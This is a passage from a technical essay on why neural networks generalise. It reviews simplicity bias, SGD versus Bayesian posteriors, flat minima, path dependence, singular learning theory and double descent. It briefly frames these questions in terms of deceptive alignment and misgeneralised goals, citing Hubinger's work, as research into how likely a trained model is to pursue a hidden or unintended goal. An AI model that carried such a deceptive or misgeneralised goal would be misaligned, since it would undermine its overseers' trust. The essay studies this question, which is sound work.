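P(f) ≤ 2^−(aK(f) + b),

where a and b depend on the network but not on f. Valle Pérez and colleagues took this bound from earlier work by Kamaludin Dingle and two of them on input-output maps in general, including the map from RNA sequences to folded shapes. The map has to be much simpler than its typical output, and many inputs have to lead to the same output. It also must not mostly produce outputs that only look random, like the digits of π, because a compression program would mistake them for complex ones. As Mingard and colleagues (2019) point out, the only rigorous proof is for true Kolmogorov complexity and sufficiently complex functions. Why the bound works so well for small systems and compression programs is not fully understood.

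The bound also does not imply that a network has any bias, since a network that computed every function with equal probability would satisfy it. The perceptron theorem matters because it establishes a bias without assuming one.

Even when a bias exists, the bound is only an upper limit on a function's probability. It keeps complex functions improbable, but simple functions can be improbable too. "Constant 1" is as simple as "constant 0", yet the two-input perceptron computes "constant 0" a quarter of the time and "constant 1" never. AND is as short to write as OR and has probability zero. Valle Pérez and colleagues mention a statistical result that most random draws land near the bound, but this doesn't establish how probable a particular function is. A policy such as "go to red things" may therefore have a short description, but that is weak evidence that a given architecture makes it likely.

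### Weakening the bias

Showing that networks have a simplicity bias does not show that they generalise because of it. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested this by making the bias weaker. They used ten-layer networks with 40 units in each layer. The units applied tanh, an S-shaped function that flattens out for large positive and negative inputs. They drew the starting weights from bell curves with a spread σ_w between 1 and 8. In such networks a large spread leads to what physicists call a chaotic regime, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, so similar inputs can get unrelated outputs. (In ReLU networks the spread makes hardly any difference to the bias.)

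Each network trained on 64 of the 128 seven-bit inputs until it made no errors on them, and was then tested on the other 64. For simple target functions, the networks with σ_w = 8 did much worse than those with σ_w = 1. The σ_w = 8 networks usually learned functions more complex than the target, whereas the most common result with σ_w = 1 was simpler than the target. Both did badly on very complex targets. A learner that chose uniformly at random among the 2^64 functions that fit the training labels did no better than guessing, whatever the target's complexity.

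What seems odd is that the σ_w = 8 networks still have an enormous simplicity bias. Mingard and colleagues (2025) estimate that their simplest functions are about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. This is not enough, because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. Suppose P(f) is proportional to 2^(−αK). The total probability of all functions with complexity K is then proportional to

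2^K × 2^(−αK) = 2^((1 − α)K).

With α = 1 the two effects cancel, and a random draw is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. With α = 0.8, if two levels of complexity differ by 100 bits, each function at the simpler level is 2^80 times as probable as each function at the more complex level. But the more complex level has 2^100 times as many functions, so a random draw is about a million times as likely to land there. The σ_w = 1 networks had a nearly flat distribution over complexity, while the σ_w = 8 networks mostly produced complex functions.

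Mingard and colleagues (2025) also discarded every function above a chosen complexity limit. The uniform learner's error grew steadily as they raised this limit past the complexity of the target. The error of the σ_w = 1 networks hardly changed, so a hard limit on complexity adds little when the soft bias is already this strong.

On photographs and handwritten digits, fully connected tanh networks again made more errors as σ_w increased, and random draws again gave more complex labellings. The gap between strongly and weakly biased networks narrowed when a quarter or half of the digit labels were wrong, as it had for complex Boolean targets. These networks are too large for a full calculation, so the match with the small network is only qualitative.

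The preprint version of *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) proves in an appendix that the prior over functions becomes uniform in the fully chaotic limit, which is the case the no free lunch theorem covers.

This experiment is the best evidence that the bias at initialisation matters for generalisation. It doesn't isolate that bias, though, because larger starting weights can also change how training proceeds. It also only weakened the bias, since Mingard and colleagues (2025) could not make it much stronger. They caution that much of the recent progress in large models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the training method adds.

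### Measures of simplicity that disagree

The experiments so far have measured simplicity in several ways. Description length is the length of a program or formula for the function, and entropy measures how balanced its outputs are. Sensitivity is the fraction of cases in which flipping one input bit changes the output.

Any Boolean function with outputs −1 and 1 is a weighted sum of parities, where each parity depends on whether the number of ones among some chosen bits is odd or even. A parity's frequency is the number of bits it uses. Averaging these frequencies, with each weighted by the square of its parity's coefficient, and dividing by the number of input bits gives exactly the sensitivity. For continuous inputs such as images, a low-frequency function is one whose output varies slowly as the input changes.

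The other measures can disagree sharply, as these functions of seven bits show.

| Function | Description | Entropy | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| constant 0 | very short | 0 | 0 |
| copy one bit | very short | 1 | 0.14 |
| parity of all seven bits | short: count the ones, check if odd | 1 | 1 |
| 1 on ten scattered inputs, 0 elsewhere | about 48 bits, to list the inputs | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| a typical function | about 128 bits | about 1 | about 0.5 |

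Parity is simpler than the ten-input function by program length but more complex by entropy and sensitivity. The ranking by description length also depends on the description language. One measure Valle Pérez and colleagues used is the size of a formula that joins AND-terms with OR. Parity needs 64 terms in such a formula, one for each input with an odd number of ones, because no two of these inputs differ in only one bit. The ten-input function needs ten terms.

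Entropy alone does not explain which functions networks favour. Mingard and colleagues (2019) examined the functions of a seven-input perceptron that output 1 on exactly half of the inputs, and found that the seven most probable each copy one input bit. Parity also outputs 1 on half of the inputs, but no perceptron can compute it. When Valle Pérez and colleagues trained small networks on target functions that all had an entropy of 1, the error still tended to rise with the target's Lempel–Ziv complexity. The complexity measures correlated with one another among the functions they sampled, so it is hard to tell which one a network's prior follows most closely.

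For functions like parity, sensitivity to input changes seems to be a better guide to the prior than program length. Mingard and colleagues (2019) cite a theoretical result by Giacomo De Palma and colleagues that infinitely wide random networks favour functions whose outputs are robust to changes in the input.

The evidence on transformers, the architecture behind current language models, is more indirect. Mingard and colleagues (2025) cite a study by Satwik Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022) as reporting a simplicity bias in transformers. The study examined sparse Boolean functions, which depend on only a few of their input bits. These functions have low sensitivity because flipping any of the other bits doesn't change the output.

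Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, studied language models using another measure of simplicity. At successive stages of training, they tested Pythia, a family of transformer language models, on artificial text that reproduced only the frequencies of single tokens (words or pieces of words) or of pairs of neighbouring tokens. The models' error on this text first fell, then rose as they came to rely on longer patterns. Late in training it fell again, because the models picked up the text's statistics from the passage they were given.

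Image networks went through a similar early stage. When Belrose and colleagues edited photographs so that their average pixel values and correlations matched those of another class, networks early in training assigned them to that class. This may help explain why Hubinger's classifier sorted by colour, since average colour is one of the simplest image statistics. However, these results concern the order in which networks learn patterns and do not measure P(f).

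### Weight penalties

P(f) is an implicit prior, but developers can also add an explicit one. The usual way is to penalise large weights, so that training minimises

−ln P(D | w) + λ Σ wᵢ²,

where the first term measures misfit to the data D and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the prior on each weight is a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ, the negative logarithm of the prior is Σ wᵢ² / (2σ²) plus a constant. By Bayes' rule, minimising the penalised misfit with λ = 1/(2σ²) then finds the weight setting with the highest posterior density. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, notes that this reading breaks down for most large networks today. Their training shrinks the weights in a separate step, called decoupled weight decay, instead of adding a penalty to the objective.

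A penalty on weights also differs from P(f), because it ranks a function by the single weight setting with the smallest penalty, whereas P(f) adds up the probability of all the settings that compute the function. In the two-input perceptron, suppose that every weight is a whole multiple of a small step s. The smallest penalty for "copy x₁" is λs², with weights (s, 0). The smallest for OR is 2λs², with weights (s, s). After training on the single example (1,0) with label 1, the penalty therefore selects "copy x₁". But a random draw of weights that fit the example is still about twice as likely to compute OR, and the two functions disagree about (0,1).

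Musat proves a link between the cheapest setting and program length. Again let s be the step between allowed weight values, let ‖θ‖² be the sum of the squared weights, and let K(f) be the true Kolmogorov complexity of f. Then, as K(f) goes to infinity,

(smallest ‖θ‖² of any network that computes f) / s² ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f),

where "~" means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1. So the paper's title leaves out a logarithm.

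The logarithm comes from the positions of the nonzero weights. Each nonzero weight adds at least s² to the sum. Its value carries only a fixed number of bits, but its position in a large table of mostly zero weights carries many more. Describing a network with k nonzero weights takes about k log₂ k bits, so the network cannot have many fewer nonzero weights than the formula gives. To show that about this many are enough, Musat stores a program in the positions of the nonzero weights and adds a small circuit that reads and runs it. For a program of a million bits, the formula gives about 50,000 nonzero weights, though it is exact only in the limit.

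The theorem needs strong assumptions. The network has to be a transformer that applies the same block repeatedly and gains memory at each step, so that it can run any program. Its weights have a fixed precision and a maximum size, but the network can be as wide as necessary. The function must produce an output for every input. The theorem applies to the best possible weights, which gradient descent may never find. A penalty also chooses functions about as well as a preference for short programs would only if its strength matches the complexity of the task.

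Musat also asked whether random weights in this architecture give a prior like Solomonoff's universal prior, and the preliminary answer is mostly negative. If one draws the weights independently and lets the network grow without limit, either the expected number of nonzero weights stays finite and almost no network ever outputs anything, or that number also grows without limit and networks with small weights almost never occur. Musat leaves open whether the second case could still produce a sensible prior over programs. These results do not contradict the near cancellation that Mingard and colleagues found in 2025, which is for networks that do not loop.

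Kolmogorov complexity also ignores running time, and the networks in Musat's theorem can loop for as long as a program requires. An ordinary transformer applies a fixed number of layers to each token, so unless it can write out intermediate steps, it may be unable to compute a function whose only short programs are slow.

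## Whether gradient descent follows that prior

How often a function appears among random weight settings that fit the training data may be a poor guide to how often gradient descent finds it. Mingard and colleagues (2020) compared the two frequencies directly, again treating functions as the hypotheses.

They call the first quantity, the posterior, P_B(f | S), where S is the training set and B stands for Bayesian. The second quantity, P_OPT(f | S), is the probability that an optimizer ends at f:

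P_OPT(f | S) = ∫∫ 1[f_θ′ = f] P_OPT(θ′ | θ, S) P(θ) dθ dθ′.

As before, P(θ) is the distribution of the starting weights θ, and P_OPT(θ′ | θ, S) is the probability that training from θ stops at the weights θ′. P_OPT(f | S) measures the size of the function f's basin of attraction, the set of starting weights from which training leads to f.

The two-input perceptron shows how the two probabilities can differ. Its only training example was the input (1,0) with label 1. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the input it multiplies, so this example changes w₁ but not w₂. If w₁ starts positive, the network already fits the example. If w₁ starts negative, small steps raise it to just above zero, where training stops. If w₂ is negative, its magnitude is then almost certainly larger than that of w₁, so the network computes "x₁ and not x₂".

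| Function | P_B | P_OPT, stopping at the first fit | P_OPT, training much longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| copy x₁ | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| x₁ and not x₂ | 1/4 | 3/8 | 0 |

The last column assumes a measure of error that keeps falling as w₁ grows, as the usual one for classification does, so training eventually makes w₁ exceed w₂ in size, whatever w₂ was. P_OPT therefore depends on both the starting weights and when training stops. In this case, neither stopping rule reproduces P_B.

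### Comparing a million training runs with random draws

In their main experiment, Mingard and colleagues trained a network a million times to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. The network had two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units and was trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small batch of examples. Every run used the same 10,000 training images but new starting weights, and stopped after the first epoch (pass through the training set) that left no training errors. After each run, the researchers recorded the network's labels for 100 test images, which can be labeled in 2^100, or about 10^30, ways.

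Random draws would almost never fit 10,000 labels, so the researchers estimated P_B with the Gaussian-process approximation for wide networks. When they measured error as the squared difference from a target of −1 or 1, they could sample functions directly from the resulting posterior, and they drew a million. Cross-entropy, the more common measure of error in classification, required a further approximation.

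The two samples shared 913 functions, which accounted for 97.7% of the training runs and 99.96% of the Gaussian-process draws. A few tens of functions made up 90% of each sample, and their probabilities under SGD and the Gaussian process typically agreed within a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process.

A factor of ten is small compared with the range of P_B, which the researchers estimate spans hundreds of orders of magnitude among functions that fit the training data. Good generalisation needs a preference this strong because accurate labellings are so rare. More than half of the 10^30 possible labellings get between 47 and 53 test images wrong, while only about 167,000 get three or fewer wrong. But the researchers could measure P_OPT only for functions that training produced, and they conjecture that it falls just as steeply for functions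 that generalise badly.

The agreement also held for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing and for a recurrent network on film reviews. It was looser with cross-entropy, possibly because of the extra approximation. Adding max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch of an image, raised the probability of the best function the convolutional network found, under both P_B and P_OPT. The average error fell from 2.25% to 1.96%.

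The choice of optimizer and its settings had smaller effects. With Adam, a variant of SGD that adapts the step size for each weight, the digit network's error rose from 1.13% with batches of 32 images to 2.67% with batches of 512. Making the steps four times larger reduced the error to 2.14%. With squared error, by contrast, networks trained with larger batches generalised better. Adam and Adagrad produced similar distributions over functions, as did RMSprop and Adadelta, but the two pairs differed noticeably from each other.

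Mingard and colleagues conclude that the prior explains why large networks generalise at all, and that the optimizer accounts for finer differences. They argue informally that the two probabilities should agree because, if one function occupies vastly more of the weight space than another, training is likely to reach it from more starting points, even though other factors also affect where training ends up. They compare this with the evolution of RNA, where a search tends to arrive first at the folded shapes that many sequences produce.

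If this argument is right, the agreement should weaken when the differences in P_B are smaller, and it did. With 20% of the training labels randomised, the average error was 13.4% for SGD but 5.8% for the Gaussian process. The functions that both methods found still made up 99.3% of the Gaussian-process draws but only 24.3% of the SGD training runs. This exception matters in practice because real training data often contain errors.

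The experiments covered small two-label tasks. They used at most 100 test examples because doubling the test set would roughly square the number of runs needed. The networks were wide enough for the Gaussian process to approximate them reasonably well, and none was trained by reinforcement learning. Agreement within a factor of ten is also less informative when two functions are both probable. If P_B favours "go to red things" over "go to doors" by three to one, a tenfold error could reverse the order.

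### Solutions that fit but generalise badly

Two experiments show that gradient descent can reach solutions that generalise badly, so an inability to reach them cannot explain why it generalises well. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues reported the first, the random-label experiment, in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They trained the same convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with true labels and with random ones, keeping the training settings the same. It reached 100% training accuracy in both cases, but test accuracy was about 86% with true labels and 10%, the level of guessing, with random ones. Fitting the random labels took only a small constant factor longer. On ImageNet, a larger set with 1,000 classes, a network fitted 95.2% of more than a million random labels.

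If half of the CIFAR-10 images keep their true labels and the other half get random ones, a network that can fit any labels can fit all of these. It would then predict the true labels perfectly on the first half and no better than chance on the second. So a network trained only on the first half could fit it perfectly and still make useless predictions on other images. Gradient descent can find such a solution when the randomly labeled half is in the training data, but does not find it otherwise. Weight decay and random cropping of the images are not the main reason, since test accuracy with true labels fell only from 89% to 86% when Zhang and colleagues switched off both.

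Tom Goldstein's group built such bad solutions deliberately. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, trained networks to minimise

(1 − β) × (error on the training labels) + β × (a penalty for correct answers on held-out examples),

where β sets how strongly training pushes towards wrong answers. On photographs of house numbers, an ordinary network and one trained this way both had 100% training accuracy. They shared the same architecture, starting weights and other settings, but the ordinary network got 97.1% of test images right and the other 28.2%.

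On a small two-class problem, the group also started this procedure from many points along an ordinary training run. It found a bad solution close to each one, with test accuracy below 53%, while the ordinary run ended at 98.5%. This shows that bad solutions are not rare or far from the path that training takes. Thirteen optimizers, including two that do not follow gradients, also gave good test accuracy with one image network, which suggests that the details of SGD are not the cause of good generalization.

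### Flat minima and volume

Huang and colleagues explain this by flatness. A minimum is a weight setting that no small change improves. It is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the training error, and sharp if they raise it a lot. In their two-class problem, the good network drew the boundary between the classes far from the training points. The bad network's minimum was sharp because the network put many points in small regions surrounded by the other class, so a slight change in the weights moved the boundary across those points.

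In a space with many dimensions, a small difference in width makes an enormous difference in volume. If r is the distance from the minimum to the edge of its low-error region in a random direction, the volume of that region is proportional to the average of rⁿ, where n is the number of weights. In one of the group's networks, which had 269,722 weights, a region 1% wider in every direction has more than 10^1,165 times the volume, so a random search is far more likely to land in it.

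However, flatness depends on how the weights are scaled. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten leaves the function unchanged but changes the flatness. Huang and colleagues corrected for this by rescaling the weights before comparing minima. They estimated each minimum's volume from 3,000 random directions, but an average of rⁿ can depend almost entirely on a few long directions that such a sample misses.

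*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) reports that minima became much smaller when the researchers added wrongly labelled examples to the training data, even when they amounted to only about 3% of the original set. The exceptions were some CIFAR-10 runs with few wrong labels, where the volume estimates were less reliable. The overall result supports the volume explanation but leaves it incomplete, because P_B depends on the total volume of the bad solutions. A huge number of small regions could together outweigh a few large ones, just as the many complex functions outweighed the simple ones in the tanh networks with large starting weights.

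### Replacing gradient descent with random search

Guess and check measures total volume directly by drawing random weights until a network fits the training data. Each network it accepts is an exact sample from P_B, with no Gaussian process involved. It works only for tiny training sets. Guessing labels by coin toss would match all 16 labels in a two-class training set once in 65,536 tries on average, and the estimate given earlier for 10,000 handwritten digits implies about 10^620 draws.

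In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) used guess and check and other gradient-free searches. They reported that, with few training examples, these methods reached test accuracy comparable to SGD's, and concluded that good generalisation does not depend strongly on the optimizer.

*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) traced much of this result to the starting weights. Chiang and colleagues had drawn each weight uniformly between −1 and 1. Weights that large produce large outputs, so the loss becomes tiny as soon as the labels are right. The gradients then almost vanish, and SGD stops with the class boundary still close to the training points. Guess and check avoids this problem because rescaling a layer of a ReLU network does not change its classifications.

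Peleg and Hein tested this on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, with 2,000 networks for each method. With the original starting weights, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess and check. With a standard initialisation, which uses smaller weights in wider layers, accuracy rose to 96.3% for SGD and hardly changed for guess and check. They also ran SGD on networks that guess and check had found, which already fitted the training data, and test accuracy improved in almost every case.

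The prior alone raises accuracy from about 50%, the level of guessing, to 83%, and SGD removes more than three quarters of the remaining errors. Such a large improvement over the prior is hard to reconcile with the close match on 10,000 digits in the 2020 experiments, though the settings differ in several ways. Peleg and Hein object that the Gaussian process describes infinitely wide networks rather than practical ones. Mingard and colleagues found that the agreement became closer as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images, so 16 images may be an unfavourable case. Guess and check cannot settle the question because it is unusable with thousands of examples.

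The gap also depends on the network's shape. In Peleg and Hein's experiments, wider networks generalised better under SGD but not under guess and check, while extra layers tended to hurt both. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves results for a simpler problem, matrix factorisation. The network multiplies several matrices together and has to recover a target matrix from incomplete measurements. The target's rows are all combinations of a few rows.

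As the width of this network grows, guess and check becomes no better than a random draw that ignores the data. When the network is very wide, the entries of the product behave like independent random numbers, so measuring some of them gives no information about the rest. This is the no free lunch situation again, but gradient descent avoids it. With linear units and suitable scaling, guess and check instead approaches perfect generalisation as layers are added. The result for width also covers units such as tanh, whose output changes sign with the input, but not ReLU units.

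For ReLU networks, Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved a more favourable result. Suppose a small network of width w and depth d explains the data, and we draw the weights of a larger network, of width W and depth D, uniformly at random from those that fit n training examples. Up to constants and logarithms, its probability of error on a new example is then at most about

w d W D / n.

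The larger network needs fewer examples than it has weights (roughly W²D) because the small network can fit inside it in a vast number of ways. Only the weights leading into the small network's units have to take particular values, about wW in each layer, and most of the others can vary freely. The bound is still weak in practice. For the 1,024-unit digit network, W × D is already 2,048, so with 10,000 examples the bound guarantees nothing unless w is tiny.

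### Path dependence

Even if gradient descent departs from P_B, it might do so in the same way every time. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger treats path dependence as a range. When it is high, runs that differ only in their random seed can produce very different models, because what a network learns early affects what it learns later. Forecasting the result requires following the order of learning. When path dependence is low, training reaches much the same solution whatever happens on the way, so a forecast only has to compare the finished solutions. The classifier that always sorted by colour was close to the low end of this range. Grokking, in which a network that has memorised its data later switches to a general rule, also suggests low path dependence.

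The best-known evidence for the high end concerns BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the random starting weights of the final layer and in the order of the training examples. On ordinary test sentences, all scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On pairs that swap subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

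This shows that similar runs can generalise very differently, but it doesn't show that the route caused the difference. Independent draws from P_B would also differ if many functions had similar posterior probabilities. Isolating the effect of the route requires changing something that affects training but not the prior.

Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* by varying the overall size of the starting weights. They used image networks with batch normalisation, which brings the signals in each layer to a standard size. Multiplying the starting weights by a constant therefore hardly changes which functions randomly drawn weights produce, so P_B should stay nearly the same.

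With plain SGD and small steps, average test accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% with the smallest starting weights to 58.6% with the largest, although training accuracy was above 99.5% throughout. Extending training from 300 epochs to 5,000 left the gap essentially unchanged. With Adam, the gap was only 4.3 percentage points.

Larger steps combined with a penalty on the weights nearly eliminated the gap for SGD as well. Part of the reason is simple arithmetic. If step k has size ηₖ and the penalty has strength λ, the penalty multiplies the weights by about 1 − ληₖ at that step. After many steps, the contribution of the starting weights has shrunk by a factor of about

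exp(−λ Σ ηₖ).

In one setting that Das and colleagues tried, this comes to less than 1%, and the gap was 0.3 points. The number of epochs matters only through this sum, so training for many epochs with tiny steps and no penalty doesn't help. A well-tuned standard recipe had no measurable gap and reached 94.2% accuracy.

Path dependence of this kind therefore seems avoidable with good training methods, at least for one dataset and one aspect of the starting weights. But models with equal accuracy can still compute different functions, as the BERT copies showed. Low path dependence also does not mean that training follows P_B. In the perceptron example, every long run with a negative w₂ ends at "copy x₁", although half of the random draws with a negative w₂ that fit the data compute something else.

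Reinforcement learning adds another source of path dependence. All the experiments above used a training set fixed in advance, whereas a reinforcement learning agent's actions determine which data it receives. A maze agent that turns left early on sees different corridors from one that turns right, so the two runs have different training sets and there is no single P_B(f | S) to compare them with.

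Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, ran the same training ten times on a simulated running robot, changing only the random seed. When they split the runs into two groups of five, the groups' average learning curves differed so much that they could have come from different algorithms. Some of that variation is in how well the agents learned, so it is weaker evidence about which of several equally successful policies training selects.

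## When more data and larger models outweigh the prior

Taking logarithms of Bayes' rule shows how much data it takes to overrule a prior. If the training examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) are independent given the hypothesis, the comparison between two hypotheses becomes a sum:

ln [P(h₁ | D) / P(h₂ | D)] = ln [P(h₁) / P(h₂)] + Σᵢ ln [P(yᵢ | xᵢ, h₁) / P(yᵢ | xᵢ, h₂)].

The prior contributes one fixed term to the log posterior odds of h₁ over h₂, and each example adds another. If each example raises these log odds by d on average, n examples raise them by about nd, which eventually outweighs any prior preference for h₂ unless the prior of h₁ is zero.

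Suppose the prior odds favour "go to red things" over "go to doors" by 2^100 to 1, and every training maze is labelled with the correct choice, which is always the door. In a maze with a blue door and a red decoy, each policy gives probability 0.9 to its own target and 0.1 to the other. Each such maze adds ln 9, or about 2.2, to the log odds in favour of "go to doors", while the prior contributes 100 ln 2, or about 69.3, against it. So 32 of these mazes outweigh the prior. If only one training maze in 10,000 is of this kind, outweighing the prior takes about 320,000 training mazes. If none is, both policies fit the data equally well, and the odds stay at 2^100 to 1 in favour of "go to red things".

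Dataset size alone therefore doesn't show whether the prior still matters. Real networks are more complicated because their weights vary continuously and many solutions fit almost equally well.

### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe set out in a 2009 book, deals with this case. Its hypotheses are weight settings, which it groups into regions around particular solutions. Let L(w) be the loss of the weights w, meaning the average of −ln of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. After n examples, the posterior weight of a region U around a solution w* is proportional to

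Z(U) = ∫ e^(−nL(w)) φ(w) dw, taken over U,

where φ is the prior density of the weights. A setting whose loss exceeds that of w* by much more than 1/n adds almost nothing to this integral. So Z(U) is roughly e^(−nL(w*)) times the volume of the settings whose excess loss is below 1/n.

As ε shrinks, the volume of settings with excess loss below ε shrinks like ε^λ, apart from a logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient of the solution. Putting ε = 1/n gives a volume of about n^(−λ), and therefore

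−ln Z(U) ≈ nL(w*) + λ ln n.

This quantity is the region's free energy, and the region with the lowest free energy has the most posterior probability. A small λ means many settings near the solution fit the data almost as well. Examples with two weights show how λ depends on the shape of the loss.

| Excess loss near the solution | Settings with excess loss below ε | λ |
|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | a disc of area πε | 1 |
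| w₁², with w₂ having no effect | a strip of width 2ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |
| w₁⁴, with w₂ having no effect | a strip of width 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 |
| w₁²w₂² | a cross along both axes | 1/2 |

In the top row, both weights matter and λ is half the number of weights, as in classical statistics. Neural networks are "singular" because they contain the kinds of redundancy shown in the other rows, which makes λ smaller. For example, the cross arises when a network that computes w₁w₂x has to output zero, because either weight can vary freely when the other is zero.

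Solution A has a loss of 0.100 and λ = 5. Solution B fits slightly better, with a loss of 0.099, but occupies far less volume, with λ = 50.

| Examples n | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | Favoured solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,046 | 1,451 | A, by a factor of about e^404 |
| 600,000 | 60,067 | 60,065 | nearly equal |
| 1,000,000 | 100,069 | 99,691 | B, by a factor of about e^378 |

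The preferred model changes where 0.001n = 45 ln n, near n = 600,000. Below that, a 1% difference in loss is too small to outweigh the difference in volume.

If A and B had exactly the same loss, the gap would be 45 ln n in favour of A, so more data would strengthen the preference for A. More data did not change the odds in the mazes, but would here because each region contains many slightly different functions. More data rule out those that only nearly fit, and do so faster around B, where a small change in the weights is more likely to raise the loss.

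The formula holds in the limit of large n and leaves out a constant, which includes the effect of φ. It also describes a Bayesian posterior, which gradient descent may not follow. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the formula to reinforcement learning by replacing the loss with regret, the shortfall from the best achievable reward. The extended formula predicts that agents move in stages from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret.

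### Measuring λ and volume in trained networks

Nobody knows the true λ of a large language model, but researchers can estimate it. If volume grows as ε^λ, weight settings drawn from the posterior near w* have an average excess loss of about λ/n. An estimator by Edmund Lau and colleagues therefore moves the weights randomly near a trained solution, averages the increase in loss, and multiplies that average by the number of examples.

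In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) connected λ to description length. A dataset can be sent in two parts, first a model and then the data in a code based on that model. Specifying a region that fills a fraction V of weight space takes log₂(1/V) bits, so a solution that fills more of the space takes fewer bits to describe. They proved that, if some weight setting matches the true distribution, this two-part code can come within about λ log₂ n bits of the shortest possible. The architecture serves as the description language here, so the description length may differ from the length of an ordinary program.

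They then tested Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights. They rounded the weights to evenly spaced levels and found the fewest levels that kept the loss from rising by more than 0.5. Checkpoints with a higher estimated λ needed more levels, and the relation was nearly linear over much of training (R² = 0.98). Both quantities rose during training, so a shared trend may account for part of this fit. The theory also predicts a linear relation between λ and the logarithm of the number of levels, but the reported fit uses the number itself. The result supports using λ to rank checkpoints by complexity more than it supports the exact formula.

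Urdshals and colleagues caution that their estimates depend on the settings of the random walk and probably differ from the true values. Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, showed theoretically that such estimates are unaffected by patterns in the data below a certain strength. A rare pattern, such as an occasional blue door, could be too weak to affect them.

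Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimated volume directly. Starting from a trained network, they moved the weights in random directions until the output distribution had changed by a set amount. They found that simple random sampling, which Huang and colleagues had used, typically underestimates the volume by millions of orders of magnitude. They reduced this error by sampling the flatter directions more often.

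A Pythia model with 31 million weights has an estimated chance of about 1 in 10^360,000,000 of being drawn from its starting distribution. This corresponds to a description length of about 39 bits per weight, more than the 32 bits computers commonly use to store one. Either the estimated probability is still much too low, or the starting distribution is an inefficient code for trained weights.

The comparisons between networks are more informative than the absolute numbers. Scherlis and Belrose trained an image network of 3.4 million weights using Huang and colleagues' method of penalizing correct answers on held-out images. It ended up with a smaller volume than an ordinary network, although its volume had been larger for much of training. The language model's volume fell throughout training, as expected if it was learning more. But as the tolerance ε decreased, volume shrank at the rate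 for a network with no redundancy, whereas estimates of λ usually show a lot of redundancy. Scherlis and Belrose suspect this is because they measured changes in output instead of loss, or because of the bell-curve prior. They do not know how close their estimates are to the true values.

Other measures of the landscape can move in the opposite direction. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) reports that language models with 170 million weights move from sharper to flatter regions early in training, the stage at which the Pythia model's estimated volume dropped rapidly. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), changes in λ coincide with the formation of known structures inside transformers, but researchers have matched the two only after training, and nobody has yet used λ to predict such a change.

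### Double descent

In *Inductive biases stick around* (2019), Hubinger argued that inductive bias does not matter less as models and datasets grow, even if data eventually outweigh a prior. The argument is based on double descent. As a model gets larger, its test error often falls, then rises to a peak near the interpolation threshold, the size at which the model can only just fit every training label, and then falls again. Test error can also follow this pattern as training time increases.

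Fitting a polynomial to ten noisy data points shows how this can happen. With fewer than ten coefficients, the polynomial usually misses some of the points. With exactly ten, only one polynomial passes through all of them, and it may oscillate wildly in between. With more than ten, infinitely many polynomials fit every point, and a learner with a soft bias can choose the one with the smallest penalty. Adding coefficients can lower that smallest penalty but never raise it, because the larger model can still express every earlier fit by setting the new coefficients to zero. Wilson argues on similar grounds that double descent is neither mysterious nor unique to neural networks.

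Hubinger reasoned that once a model fits the training data perfectly, any further improvement must come from the implicit prior. In this account, test error falls at first because the likelihood improves, and later because training finds solutions with a higher prior. Inductive bias matters least at the threshold where the model first fits the data perfectly. He concluded that among models with no training error, larger ones are in some sense simpler than smaller ones. He linked this to the case for expecting learned optimizers, which he regards as simple, compressed policies.

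One commenter replied that double descent appears only when people train far longer than necessary, and that if they stop when validation performance stops improving, larger models do better without any peak in test error. The commenter accepted that larger models and better inductive bias both help, but thought they do so smoothly across all model sizes. Another pointed out that inductive bias should matter more as the model grows with the data held fixed, but less as the data grow with the model held fixed. Developers usually increase both, so the slogan that "biases stick around" doesn't follow from model size alone.

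Another objection is that "simple" can mean either smooth or short to describe, and some functions, such as parity, are short to describe but not smooth. If training favours smooth functions, better generalisation in large models is weak evidence that training favours short algorithms.

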